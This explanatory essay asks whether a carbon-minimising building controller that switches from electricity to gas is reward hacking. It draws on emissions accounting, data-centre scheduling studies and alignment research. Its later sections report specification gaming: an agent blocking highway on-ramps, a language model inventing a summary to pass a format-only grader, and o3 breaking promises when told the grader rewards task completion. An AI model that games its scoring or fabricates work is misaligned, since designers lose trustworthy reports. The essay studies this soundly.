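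Emissions accounting fails when a climate policy covers power stations but not the forests that supply their fuel. *Fixing a Critical Climate Accounting Error* (Searchinger, Hamburg and colleagues, 2009) identified this gap in the Kyoto Protocol and the European emissions trading system. A power station could replace coal with wood and report the full reduction, even if the wood came from a cleared forest that nobody replanted. Similarly, a controller minimising emissions from a plant with wood and gas boilers would burn wood first if wood had an emission factor of zero, regardless of where the wood came from or how inefficient the wood boiler was.

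The best-known estimate of what leaving emissions uncounted could do worldwide comes from a model of markets. In *Implications of Limiting CO2 Concentrations for Land Use and Energy*, Wise, Calvin and colleagues (2009) compared a price on all carbon, including carbon released when people clear land, with a price only on carbon from fossil fuels and industry. Both prices had to keep the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere below the same limit.

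Forests expanded when the carbon price covered all carbon, because landowners had a reason to keep carbon in trees. Food prices rose, however, as crops and livestock had to compete for land. When the price covered only fossil and industrial carbon, energy crops spread and natural forests shrank drastically. According to Searchinger and colleagues, under a limit of 450 parts per million, energy crops displaced virtually all the world's natural forests and savannahs by 2065, releasing up to 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

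The limit on atmospheric carbon dioxide made the problem worse. Carbon from cleared land still entered the model's atmosphere, so fossil emissions had to fall further. That required a higher carbon price, which made energy crops even more profitable. A controller that priced all carbon equally would not have this incentive to clear forests to save fossil fuel.

These figures show the worst that a badly drawn boundary could do. They are not a forecast, since governments also protect forests by law, and no country has put a carbon price that high on fossil fuels while having no policy at all on land use. Other models give milder results. In one, land kept absorbing carbon under a policy that covered only energy, though much less than when the policy rewarded landowners for storing it.

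Merfort, Bauer and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different global model in *Bioenergy-induced land-use-change emissions with sectorally fragmented policies*. They calculated that biofuel's emission factor was 12 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule when energy and land faced the same carbon price. Without land-use regulation, it was 64 kg averaged over 80 years and 92 kg over 30. Diesel releases about 70 kg per gigajoule when burned, according to the factors listed for the building simulator EnergyPlus. Biofuel can therefore be much cleaner than diesel or dirtier, depending on land-use policy far from where the fuel is burned.

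### Methane that never reaches the burner

The gas factor of 0.18 kg per kilowatt-hour covers only what comes out of the boiler. Natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks from wells, pipelines and compressors before it reaches the boiler. The factors in EnergyPlus's manual also come from measurements of combustion, so they include the trace of methane that passes through a boiler unburned but not the upstream leaks.

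A kilowatt-hour of gas contains about 0.065 kg of methane. If a share $L$ of the gas escapes on the way, then supplying one unit to the boiler leaks $L/(1-L)$ units, and the full factor is

$$f_g = 0.18 + 0.065\,\frac{L}{1-L}\,M$$

$M$ is the number of kilograms of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as one kilogram of methane. It depends on the time horizon, because methane warms the climate strongly but mostly leaves the atmosphere within a few decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gives values for fossil methane of 29.8 over 100 years and 82.5 over 20 years. EnergyPlus uses an older 100-year value, equivalent to 23.

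Estimates of leakage vary too. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) estimates it at 2.3% of American gas production, about 60% above the official inventory. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 3% across six producing regions surveyed from aircraft, with regional figures from under 1% to almost 10%.

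| Share of gas that leaks | Gas factor over 100 years (kg/kWh) | Gas factor over 20 years (kg/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2.3% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 0.24 | 0.35 |

At 3% leakage, counting methane raises the emission factor for gas by a third over 100 years and almost doubles it over 20. This probably overstates the gas user's share, because some of the leaking wells also produce oil, and part of their leakage should be attributed to that oil. Official inventories use 100 years, but the choice of horizon is partly a value judgement about how much warming in the next two decades matters compared with later warming.

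Whether this changes the controller's best choice depends on what the saved electricity was made from. Consider again the swap of 30 kWh more gas for 20 kWh less electricity, on a grid that emits 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour. Counting only carbon dioxide, it lowers emissions by 2.6 kg. If the electricity came from a mix of coal and hydropower, adding 3% gas leakage shrinks the saving to 0.8 kg over 100 years and turns it into an increase of 2.4 kg over 20. (Coal mines leak methane as well, which would restore some of the saving.)

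If the electricity came from a gas-fired power station, leakage doesn't affect the choice. A station emitting 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour burns about 2.2 kWh of gas for each kilowatt-hour it generates, so saving 20 kWh of electricity saves 44 kWh of gas, while the building burns only 30 kWh more. This lowers emissions at any leakage rate and over any time horizon, assuming both get their gas from the same supply. A designer who adds methane to the boiler's emission factor must therefore add it to the grid's too, or the controller will favour electricity even when that means burning more gas elsewhere.

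Shipping is an example of people responding to a rule that counts only carbon dioxide, the International Maritime Organization's design-efficiency index for new ships. Natural gas does well under this index because it emits about 27% less carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than distillate fuel oil, by EnergyPlus's factors. But some gas passes through ship engines unburned. *Fugitive and Unburned Methane Emissions from Ships* (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2024) reported an average loss of 6.4% from the most common type of gas-burning ship engine.

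At that rate, and with equally efficient engines, the gas-fuelled ship causes about 19% more warming than the oil-fuelled one over 100 years and about twice as much over 20, even without counting leakage on land. The optimiser here is a shipowner choosing an engine, but a controller that switched a dual-fuel engine between oil and gas to minimise carbon dioxide would make the same mistake every day. The European Union's emissions trading system has counted ships' methane since the start of 2026.

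### Ireland's switch to diesel cars

In the remaining cases, the harm comes from something other than greenhouse gases, so the problem would remain even if those gases were counted perfectly. In July 2008 Ireland began taxing new cars according to their carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre instead of their engine size. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than similar petrol cars, so their taxes fell, and within a few years most new cars in Ireland were diesels.

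Diesel engines also emit more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Leinert, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Co-benefits? Not always*, modelled the Irish car fleet with and without the tax change. They projected that the new tax would lower the fleet's carbon dioxide emissions but raise its nitrogen oxide emissions.

Fuel data show how both can happen. Among the factors in EnergyPlus's manual, diesel releases about 6% more carbon dioxide than petrol per unit of energy and 2.7 times as much nitrogen oxide. If a diesel engine needs 20% less energy to cover the same distance, carbon dioxide falls by 15% and nitrogen oxides more than double. (These factors come from a 1996 compilation and describe industrial engines without pollution controls, so they illustrate the direction better than the size of the effect in cars.)

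Buyers and carmakers, rather than a controller, responded to a price on one pollutant by choosing engines that emitted more nitrogen oxides. In 2020, Ireland's government also added a charge for nitrogen oxides to its car registration tax.

An office building that burns more gas could have a similar problem. Burning gas without special controls emits 0.15 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, by the same manual's factors. California's power stations emitted an average of 0.24 grams in 1999. Replacing 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity with 30 of gas would then add 4.5 grams at the building and save 4.7 grams at power stations, leaving the total almost unchanged. At the higher American average rate of the time, it would have saved about 25 grams overall. EnergyPlus can report these quantities alongside carbon, since it calculates thirteen pollutants and the water evaporated in power generation.

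But the combined mass is a poor guide to health damage because, unlike with carbon dioxide, the harm depends on where the pollutants are released. Nitrogen oxides from an office flue in a city may reach far more people than those from a remote power station.

### Moving computing work towards sicker air

This conflict is clearer in data centres, because a company with many sites can choose which power stations its computers draw on. Data centres use only electricity, but a scheduling program that moves work between sites changes the mix of fuels used to generate it.

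*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024, since revised) estimates a "health price" for electricity, which is the cost of illness and early death from the air pollution that one more kilowatt-hour causes. It depends on what the power stations burn, which way the wind blows and how many people live downwind. Across 14 American grid regions, this price is only loosely related to carbon emissions (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). Across the 13 sites of one large technology company, the correlation is −0.35, meaning that sites with lower carbon emissions tended to have higher health prices.

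The team simulated moving the company's work between those sites. They started from its actual electricity use in 2023, let each site use up to 50% more, and kept the total amount of work the same.

| What the scheduler minimises | Carbon | Health cost | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill only | +1.0% | +5.9% | −5.5% |
| Carbon only | −7.2% | +2.8% | +1.2% |
| Health cost only | −0.9% | −26.3% | −2.0% |
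| Bill plus carbon at \$200 a ton | −6.0% | −2.5% | −2.9% |
| Bill, health cost and carbon at \$200 a ton | −3.7% | −22.2% | −3.2% |

Minimising carbon alone cut emissions by 0.48 million tons but added \$11 million to the health cost, or about \$23 for each ton avoided. Many economists estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at far more than that, so on these figures the carbon-only schedule might still be better overall than no scheduling.

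The carbon-only scheduler's larger failing is that it can't find the schedule in the last row, because health has no weight in its objective. That schedule emits 0.24 million tons more than the carbon-only one, but its health cost is \$98 million lower and its electricity bill is also lower. Each ton of carbon savings given up therefore avoids about \$410 of health damage.

The fourth row shows that a harm left out of the objective can also fall by chance. Adding the electricity bill to the carbon objective sent work to places with cleaner air, although the scheduler had no information about health. Minimising the bill alone had the opposite effect.

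Han and colleagues call these results illustrative. The health prices in the simulation come from WattTime, count only deaths and rely on a simplified model of how pollution travels. The study also uses the same marginal rates to plan the shifts and to measure the results, so errors in those rates wouldn't show up. Moving this much work could shrink the savings by changing which power stations respond, as it did in the Wisconsin simulations.

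### Low-carbon power that uses more water

Data centres use water in two main ways. Many evaporate it on site to cool their computers, and the power stations that supply them also evaporate water. Neither amount appears in a carbon total.

Water can replace some of the electricity used for cooling. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'*, note that dry coolers consume no water on site but usually need more energy than evaporative systems. Given a choice between the two, a controller that minimised carbon would tend to pick evaporation, even in a drought.

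Location matters more. The same paper estimates the water needed to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, at different Microsoft sites. Training would have used 2.4 million litres in Texas and 15.3 million in Washington State, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower. Moving the training from Texas to Washington would have cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 85%, based on EnergyPlus's state averages for electricity from around 2000, but increased the estimated water use sixfold.

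Timing can create the same conflict. Syed (2023) interviewed Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote that paper, for *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, and one question was whether computing should "follow or unfollow the sun". Solar power makes midday a low-carbon time to run computers, but evaporative cooling uses more water in the heat of the day.

Jiang, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WaterWise*, conclude that minimising either carbon emissions or water use alone increases the other. By their figures, hydropower emits 17 grams of carbon dioxide and uses 17 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, while coal emits about 62 times as much carbon but uses an eleventh as much water. Of the five cloud regions they studied, Zurich had the cleanest electricity but also the most water-intensive.

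Their experiments support a slightly weaker conclusion. A schedule that minimised carbon used more water than one that minimised water, and the water-minimising schedule emitted more carbon. Both schedules were optimised, so the comparison doesn't show that minimising carbon uses more water than not optimising at all. Their own scheduler gives carbon and water equal weight and counts each litre more heavily where water is scarce. Compared with running every job where it was submitted, it cut carbon by at least 21% and water by at least 14%.

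In another simulation, minimising carbon reduced total water use but increased it at the worst-affected site. *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) modelled ten data centres in America, Europe and Asia answering requests to a language model for 18 days. The baseline sent each request to the nearest site.

| Routing rule | Carbon, average site (tonnes) | Carbon, highest site (tonnes) | Water, average site (m³) | Water, highest site (m³) |
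|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest site | 111.8 | 143.5 | 1,447 | 2,091 |
| Least total carbon | 90.5 | 166.8 | 1,396 | 2,672 |
| Least total water | 103.2 | 224.5 | 1,244 | 2,010 |
| Low cost, with penalties for the worst-affected sites | 105.7 | 139.4 | 1,449 | 1,928 |

Minimising carbon lowered total emissions by 19% and total water use by 3%, but it raised the highest water use at any one site by 28% over the baseline. The totals don't show this increase, so adding a term for total water to the objective would not necessarily prevent it. The last rule in the table penalises the highest carbon and water figures at any one site, together with the electricity bill. It lowered both maximums, but lost most of the carbon saving and left total water use about the same.

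These comparisons rest on rougher data than the carbon figures. For the European and Asian sites, the researchers had to invent hourly fuel mixes based on American ones. All the water studies also assign hydropower an average amount of water per kilowatt-hour. Much of that water evaporates from reservoirs whether or not a data centre uses another kilowatt-hour, so a scheduler that uses average water factors can move work away from hydropower without saving the water those averages imply. Average carbon factors can cause the same kind of error.

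## Is source switching reward hacking or the result that was asked for?

Source switching can be either. A switch that lowers real emissions meets a total-emissions objective, but it is still a failure if it worsens something else the designer wanted. Economists who study carbon pricing tend to stress that the objective was met, while AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, tend to stress the harm to the designer's other goals.

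### Coal and gas in Britain

A carbon price charges every polluter the same amount per tonne and lets them decide how to cut emissions. A power company will make any cut that costs less than the price, such as building wind farms or burning a different fuel, and the government needn't know in advance which is cheaper. On this view, finding the cheapest switch is the whole purpose of pricing total emissions, and banning switching would only make the same cut more expensive.

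Economists' standard example is the switch from coal to gas in power stations. Let $p_c$ and $p_g$ be the prices of a unit of energy from coal and gas, $f_c$ and $f_g$ their emission factors, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_g$ the efficiencies of the stations that burn them. Gas-fired electricity becomes cheaper than coal-fired once the carbon price exceeds

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p_g/\eta_g - p_c/\eta_c}{f_c/\eta_c - f_g/\eta_g}$$

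With invented prices of £7 per megawatt-hour for coal and £13 for gas, and efficiencies of 35% and 48%, the fuel for a megawatt-hour of electricity costs £20 from coal and £27 from gas. Per megawatt-hour of electricity, the coal station emits about 0.94 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the gas station 0.38. Gas becomes cheaper than coal at a carbon price of about £12.50 per tonne.

In April 2015 the British government raised its carbon tax on power stations' fuel to about £18 per tonne, on top of a European permit price of around £5. That year coal generated about 76 terawatt-hours of electricity and gas about 100. In 2016 coal fell to 31 and gas rose to 143. At the emission rates above, replacing 43 terawatt-hours of coal power with gas power avoids about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. To avoid the same emissions by using less coal-fired electricity, Britain would have had to cut its electricity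 use by 7 or 8%.

The tax was one of several causes, as gas also became cheaper and several old coal stations closed. Marion Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, compared Britain with a weighted mix of other European countries and estimated that the tax lowered power-sector emissions by 20% to 26% in an average year between 2013 and 2017.

In Britain, much as in the office building, gas use rose while use of the other source and total emissions fell. Anyone who judged the British policy by gas consumption would have called it a failure. Under a principle named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government needs at least as many policy tools as it has goals, so if gas does harm beyond its carbon, the government should tax that harm separately.

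The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a building's controller has to compare its own gas with an estimate of what distant power stations emit. A power company pays for the carbon in fuel that it burns itself, and coal emits so much more than gas that the comparison is rarely in doubt. Even if 3% of the gas leaks and methane's warming is counted over 20 years, a gas-fired power station comes to about 0.73 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which is still less than coal. The economists' argument supports the controller's switch only if its estimate of power station emissions is good.

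### An honest score and an unwanted result

Alignment researchers start from the designer's intention. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. The score can still be accurate. When the robot arm flipped the Lego block, the block's bottom face really was higher, but the designers wanted a stack. People write objectives to get outcomes, so an accurate score is a weak justification for an outcome that nobody wanted. By this standard, there is reason to think the office agent gamed its objective, because the documentation predicted a shift towards renewable energy.

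But "unintended" can mean either that the designer did not foresee a result or that the designer did not want it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped block with Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody had foreseen that move either, but AlphaGo's designers were delighted with it. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

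In the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the ambiguity hardly matters because the behaviour is plainly bad. One language model, told to summarise an article whose file was empty, found that the scoring program checked only the format and made up a summary. Burning more gas is not plainly bad in the same way, because whether it is a fault depends on why anyone wanted to burn less.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix goals people hold for their own sake with means to those goals. For an owner who cares only about the climate, burning less gas is a means. A controller that lowers emissions some other way has done what this owner wanted, and a penalty on gas could block a switch that would have lowered emissions. For an owner who has promised to stop burning gas, using less of it is a goal in itself,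 and lower emissions at a power station don't make up for burning more.

### When can a total be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the score that policy $\pi$ can expect on the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its score on the true goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

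$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy and worsens the true goal.

A carbon total is obviously hackable if the true goal is to burn less gas. Less obviously, it is also hackable if the designer wants only lower emissions but has the wrong grid factor. Suppose the total counts electricity at 0.36 kg per kilowatt-hour when the true figure is 0.20, and counts gas correctly at 0.18. One policy uses 100 kWh of electricity and 160 kWh of gas in a day, and another uses 60 kWh of electricity and 220 kWh of gas. The second has the lower calculated total, 61.2 kg against 64.8 kg, but its true emissions are higher, 51.6 kg against 48.8 kg.

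The two factors disagree about any switch that burns between 1.1 and 2 kWh of extra gas per kilowatt-hour of electricity saved. Those limits are the two break-even ratios, 0.20/0.18 and 0.36/0.18. If the true factor is 0.35, the range shrinks to between 1.94 and 2, but it doesn't vanish. This is a simple instance of the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues. If a controller can vary its policy continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does. (The one exception is a reward that gives every policy the same score.)

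No grid factor is exact, so practically every carbon total is hackable in this sense, and the definition is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. For example, with a true factor of 0.35, a switch that looks beneficial can add at most 0.01 kg of emissions for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it saves. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

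They also prove that, with a finite list of policies, a proxy can differ from the true goal and still be safe. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom can't cause such a reversal, even though it ignores the kitchen.

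An error in the emissions factor can also be harmless in a building with few settings. Suppose technicians allow three schedules: the current one, one that burns 0.5 kWh of extra gas per kilowatt-hour of electricity saved, and one that burns 3 kWh. The 0.5 schedule ranks best and the 3 schedule worst with either factor, 0.36 or 0.20, so the error doesn't change which schedule is chosen.

The guarantee no longer holds if the controller can mix schedules. Suppose the 0.5 and 3 schedules save the same amount of electricity. Running the 0.5 schedule on three days in five and the 3 schedule on the other two burns an average of 1.5 kWh per kilowatt-hour saved, which is inside the range where the factors disagree. This makes the total hackable, but a competent optimiser would run the 0.5 schedule every day because that scores better, so optimising the total still leads to the right schedule.

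### Comparing the agent with the old controls

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too restrictive and propose one based on existing behaviour. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that arise under a "base policy". Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

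In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. An agent rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score, the negative of total commuting time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

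The natural base policy for a building is its old schedule. Imagine that under this schedule a building uses the following amounts:

| Day | Electricity (kWh) | Gas (kWh) | Total (kg CO₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 100 | 46.8 |
| Cool | 100 | 200 | 72.0 |
| Cold | 120 | 300 | 97.2 |

In these records, total emissions rise exactly in step with gas use, so an owner who studied them could reasonably expect a lower total to mean less gas. A new controller then uses 40 kWh less electricity and 40 kWh more gas every day, which lowers the total by 7.2 kg a day. The old correlation came from the weather and the schedule, and the new controller broke it by changing the schedule.

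Source switching is reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, if the owner's true goal was to use less gas, but it is an improvement if the goal was lower emissions and the emission factors are right. The controller behaves the same way in both cases. Their definition takes the true goal as given, so it can't settle the dispute between the economist and the alignment researcher.

It can still rule out some complaints. Over a run of hot summer days, a building may need more electricity for cooling and less gas for heating, so total emissions rise as gas use falls. An owner with only summer records would have had no reason to treat the total as a proxy for gas use.

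Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. If the correlation is perfect, as in the table, any gain on the proxy guarantees a gain on the true goal, but only for policies that keep to situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The new controller's cool day, with 60 kWh of electricity and 240 kWh of gas, never occurred under the old schedule. Even a perfect correlation in a building's records is therefore little evidence about a controller that runs the building differently.

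### The theorem on omitted attributes

Some goals are missing from the total altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the theorem about omitted attributes mentioned earlier. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values, such as comfort or clean air, and give the agent an objective that includes only some of them. Their model makes these assumptions:

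- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The agent's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Giving up a little of one attribute therefore always makes room for more of another.
- Each attribute has a lower limit.

If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lower limit. If one were above that limit, the agent could reduce it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher.

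A second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, moving too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the possible states with at least that utility must form a compact set.) At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough that the loss outweighs any gain.

Neither theorem applies to the office agent's gas use, because the objective does not omit gas. The carbon total penalises every unit of gas, and on a clean grid an optimiser will use less of it.

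The objective omits the boiler's nitrogen oxides, but the assumption about trade-offs doesn't hold for them. A building can't lower its gas emissions by accepting more nitrogen oxides, because both come from burning the same gas, and both fall when the controller uses less gas on a clean grid.

Reducing fresh air fits the assumptions much better. Closing the dampers saves fan power and heat, so unless the reward counts air quality, an optimiser gains from each reduction until ventilation reaches its lower limit. The building-control competition's ventilation rules raise that limit, but controllers may still push ventilation down to it.

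In a building, physical limits also cap the harm from anything the objective omits, though that harm can still be serious. A boiler that burns gas at 300 kilowatts can use at most 7,200 kWh a day, which releases 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A controller that also has to keep rooms comfortable can't run the boiler at full power in mild weather without overheating them.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

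A total that includes gas but weights it differently from how the owner would needs another model. Neth (2026) criticised the earlier theorems for considering only objectives with something missing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) notes this criticism and models an agent whose objective rises with everything the person cares about, but trades these things off at rates different from the person's.

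The theorem concerns the efficient frontier, the set of states where one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. If the possible states are bounded and the frontier contains a state that the person considers terrible, some objective of this kind drives the agent to that state.

A building's possible states are bounded, so the theorem applies. In the earlier example, 100 kWh of heat can come from a heat pump with a COP of 2 or a boiler that is 90% efficient, so the frontier runs from 50 kWh of electricity and no gas to 111 kWh of gas and no electricity. At a grid factor of 0.41, the carbon total is 20.5 kg with the heat pump and 20.0 kg with the boiler, so the controller burns only gas. Suppose the owner, for reasons beyond carbon, counts every unit of gas double. The boiler then scores 40.0 against the heat pump's 20.5, so the controller has saved half a kilogram of carbon by choosing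 the point on the frontier that the owner ranks lowest.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove harmful objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Nobody chooses emission factors to do the most damage. Their result is also somewhat reassuring, because an agent that fully optimises such an objective ends up on the frontier. It may use more gas than the owner likes, but it won't waste gas and electricity together.

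Another of their results is that, in a world with a finite number of states, none of them perfect, a single wrongly valued state is enough for disaster if the agent rates the worst state as the best. The nearest equivalent in a building is a table of 24 hourly grid emission factors with one missing entry that the software reads as zero. A controller with a large hot-water tank would shift as much of its electric heating as it could into that hour, however dirty the grid was, even though the other 23 entries were correct.

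### What happens as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. They gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting restrictions in a pandemic, dosing insulin for diabetics and playing an Atari game. They varied the agents' ability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation noise.

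More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings. In four settings the true reward dropped suddenly. In the highway setting, for instance, behaviour changed sharply once the network was large enough to learn to block the ramp, which raised the average speed.

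Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws in their rewards into three types, and carbon totals can have all three. An objective can give the right quantities the wrong weights, as when a total uses an inaccurate grid factor. It can measure the wrong thing, as when an owner wants to use less gas but asks for less carbon. Or it can cover too small an area or too short a period, as when a total counts only fuel burned on site.

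The sudden drops mean that tests on a weak agent may be a poor guide to how a stronger one will behave. This matters for building controllers because they are gaining many more settings. The office agent had two, while the competition's controllers can have dozens. An agent with too little control to shift load between sources might save energy in the expected way, while a successor with more control might learn to switch sources.

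Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly-detection task to help catch such changes. Given a trusted policy and an unknown one, the detector must classify whether the unknown policy behaves unacceptably. Their simple detectors measured how differently the two policies chose actions, and none was reliably the best across the tasks.

Comparing actions can fail because small differences accumulate. In the insulin simulation used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy can give doses close to the base policy's and still leave the patient with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a controller that kept a building's water slightly hotter at every step could burn much more gas over a winter. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because a better policy also has to act differently from the old one.

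Recent research has concentrated on language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. One model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and these models gamed their instructions 32% to 170% more often than their counterparts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained in games with built-in loopholes, including flawed proxy metrics, often learned to exploit those loopholes without being told to.

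In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem they call reward-seeking, in which a model represents the process that grades it and acts on what it believes that process rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents describing graders with opposite preferences, then compared the copies' behaviour.

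In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, a late version of the model broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model had become more sensitive to what the grader was said to reward. The effect may not be general, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

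It is still unclear why reinforcement learning would strengthen such a trait. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training favours reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The office agent is a much simpler system, and there is no evidence that it represents a grader, so its extra gas use is not reward-seeking. But the question that van der Weij and colleagues ask of language models is also worth asking here, and the two retraining runs suggested earlier would help answer it.

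### Judging a particular switch

Whether switching energy sources is a fault depends on whether the emissions total is accurate, whether the switch increases an important harm that the total leaves out, and whether the designer would accept the switch after seeing the figures for each source separately.

Accuracy comes first because a designer can't judge sensibly from a wrong total. A plant that burns wood from cleared forests and assigns it an emission factor of zero fails the accuracy test, even if its owner is satisfied with the result. Ireland's car tax failed the test for omitted harm because it favoured cars that emit more nitrogen oxides.

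Britain's switch from coal to gas does well on all three. Carbon dioxide emissions depend closely on the fuel burned, and gas-fired stations emit far less sulphur dioxide and soot than coal-fired ones. The government also wanted the switch, and in November 2015 it proposed closing the remaining coal stations by 2025 and building new gas-fired ones.

Acceptance is the hardest of the three to establish. A designer may approve of a switch only because the score improved, and the building's owner may disagree. A fairer test is to offer a choice between the controller and another that has slightly higher total emissions but uses much less gas. Someone who would choose the second controller cares about something that the total doesn't measure.

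For the office-building agent, the accuracy of the emissions total is uncertain. No published check compares the simulator's energy use with the building's meters, and Goldfeder and Sipple don't report how much gas replaced how much electricity. At California's average emissions factor for electricity, the switch lowered emissions only if the agent burned less than 1.1 kWh of extra gas per kilowatt-hour of electricity saved. If the saved electricity would have come from gas-fired stations, the limit is about 2.3 kWh. Without the ratio of gas to electricity, the change in nitrogen oxides can't be estimated either.

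The evidence is mixed on whether source switching was acceptable. The code's documentation describes the carbon term as a penalty on burning gas, so whoever wrote it would probably have been surprised to see gas use rise. But Goldfeder and Sipple saw the separate figures for gas and electricity, judged the carbon reduction clear, and explained the extra gas without treating it as a defect.

On this evidence, the agent's behaviour was not reward hacking. The agent improved its score on the objective its designers had set, and they accepted its method when they saw it. The clearest mistake was the forecast in the documentation. This judgement would have to change if metered data showed that emissions had risen, or if the building's owner had wanted to stop burning gas.

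## How can designers tell switching from saving?

Designers can tell switching from saving by recording how much of each energy source a controller uses, then comparing those amounts with what the baseline policy would have used in the same conditions. In the example below, gas emits 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and two new controllers get the same score on a grid that emits 0.40 kg:

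| | Electricity (kWh) | Gas (kWh) | All energy (kWh) | Total at 0.40 (kg) | Total at 0.15 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 50 | 150 | 49.0 | 24.0 |
| Switcher | 70 | 80 | 150 | 42.4 | 24.9 |
| Saver | 83.5 | 50 | 133.5 | 42.4 | 21.5 |

The switcher replaces 30 kWh of electricity with 30 kWh of gas. The saver uses 16.5 kWh less electricity and the same amount of gas. If the grid's emission factor falls to 0.15, close to the current British average, the switcher emits more than the old schedule did, while the saver still emits less.

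### Record each source separately

Designers can first report the use of each energy source separately, next to the baseline. If one source rises while another falls and the building provides the same comfort, the controller has switched. Adding up energy use also reveals small changes that accumulate. Pan and colleagues' detectors compared actions, so they could miss such changes.

This check would take almost no work for the office building. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a log with one field for the boiler's gas power and others for the electrical power of the water pumps, the fans and the refrigeration cycle. All the readings are in watts, so dividing a five-minute reading by 12,000 gives kilowatt-hours. The simulator and the real building use the same record format, so the same few lines of code can total the readings from either.

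The published records make it slightly harder to tell switching from saving. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the data, *smart buildings*, lists separate fields for the cost of electricity and the cost of gas but only one for carbon. An analyst can still recover the quantities of electricity and gas by dividing each cost by its price. According to Google's documentation, the code uses gas prices that vary by month and electricity prices that vary by hour, with different rates at weekends.

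The software estimates the logged powers from device readings and equipment ratings. If it overestimates gas use by 10% under every policy, comparing policies still gives the right direction of change. But if the error grows with the water temperature, the estimates could show a switch that never happened or hide a real one. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a gas meter's flow rate as a possible building measurement, and comparing the estimates with such a meter's readings would show whether the error varies with temperature.

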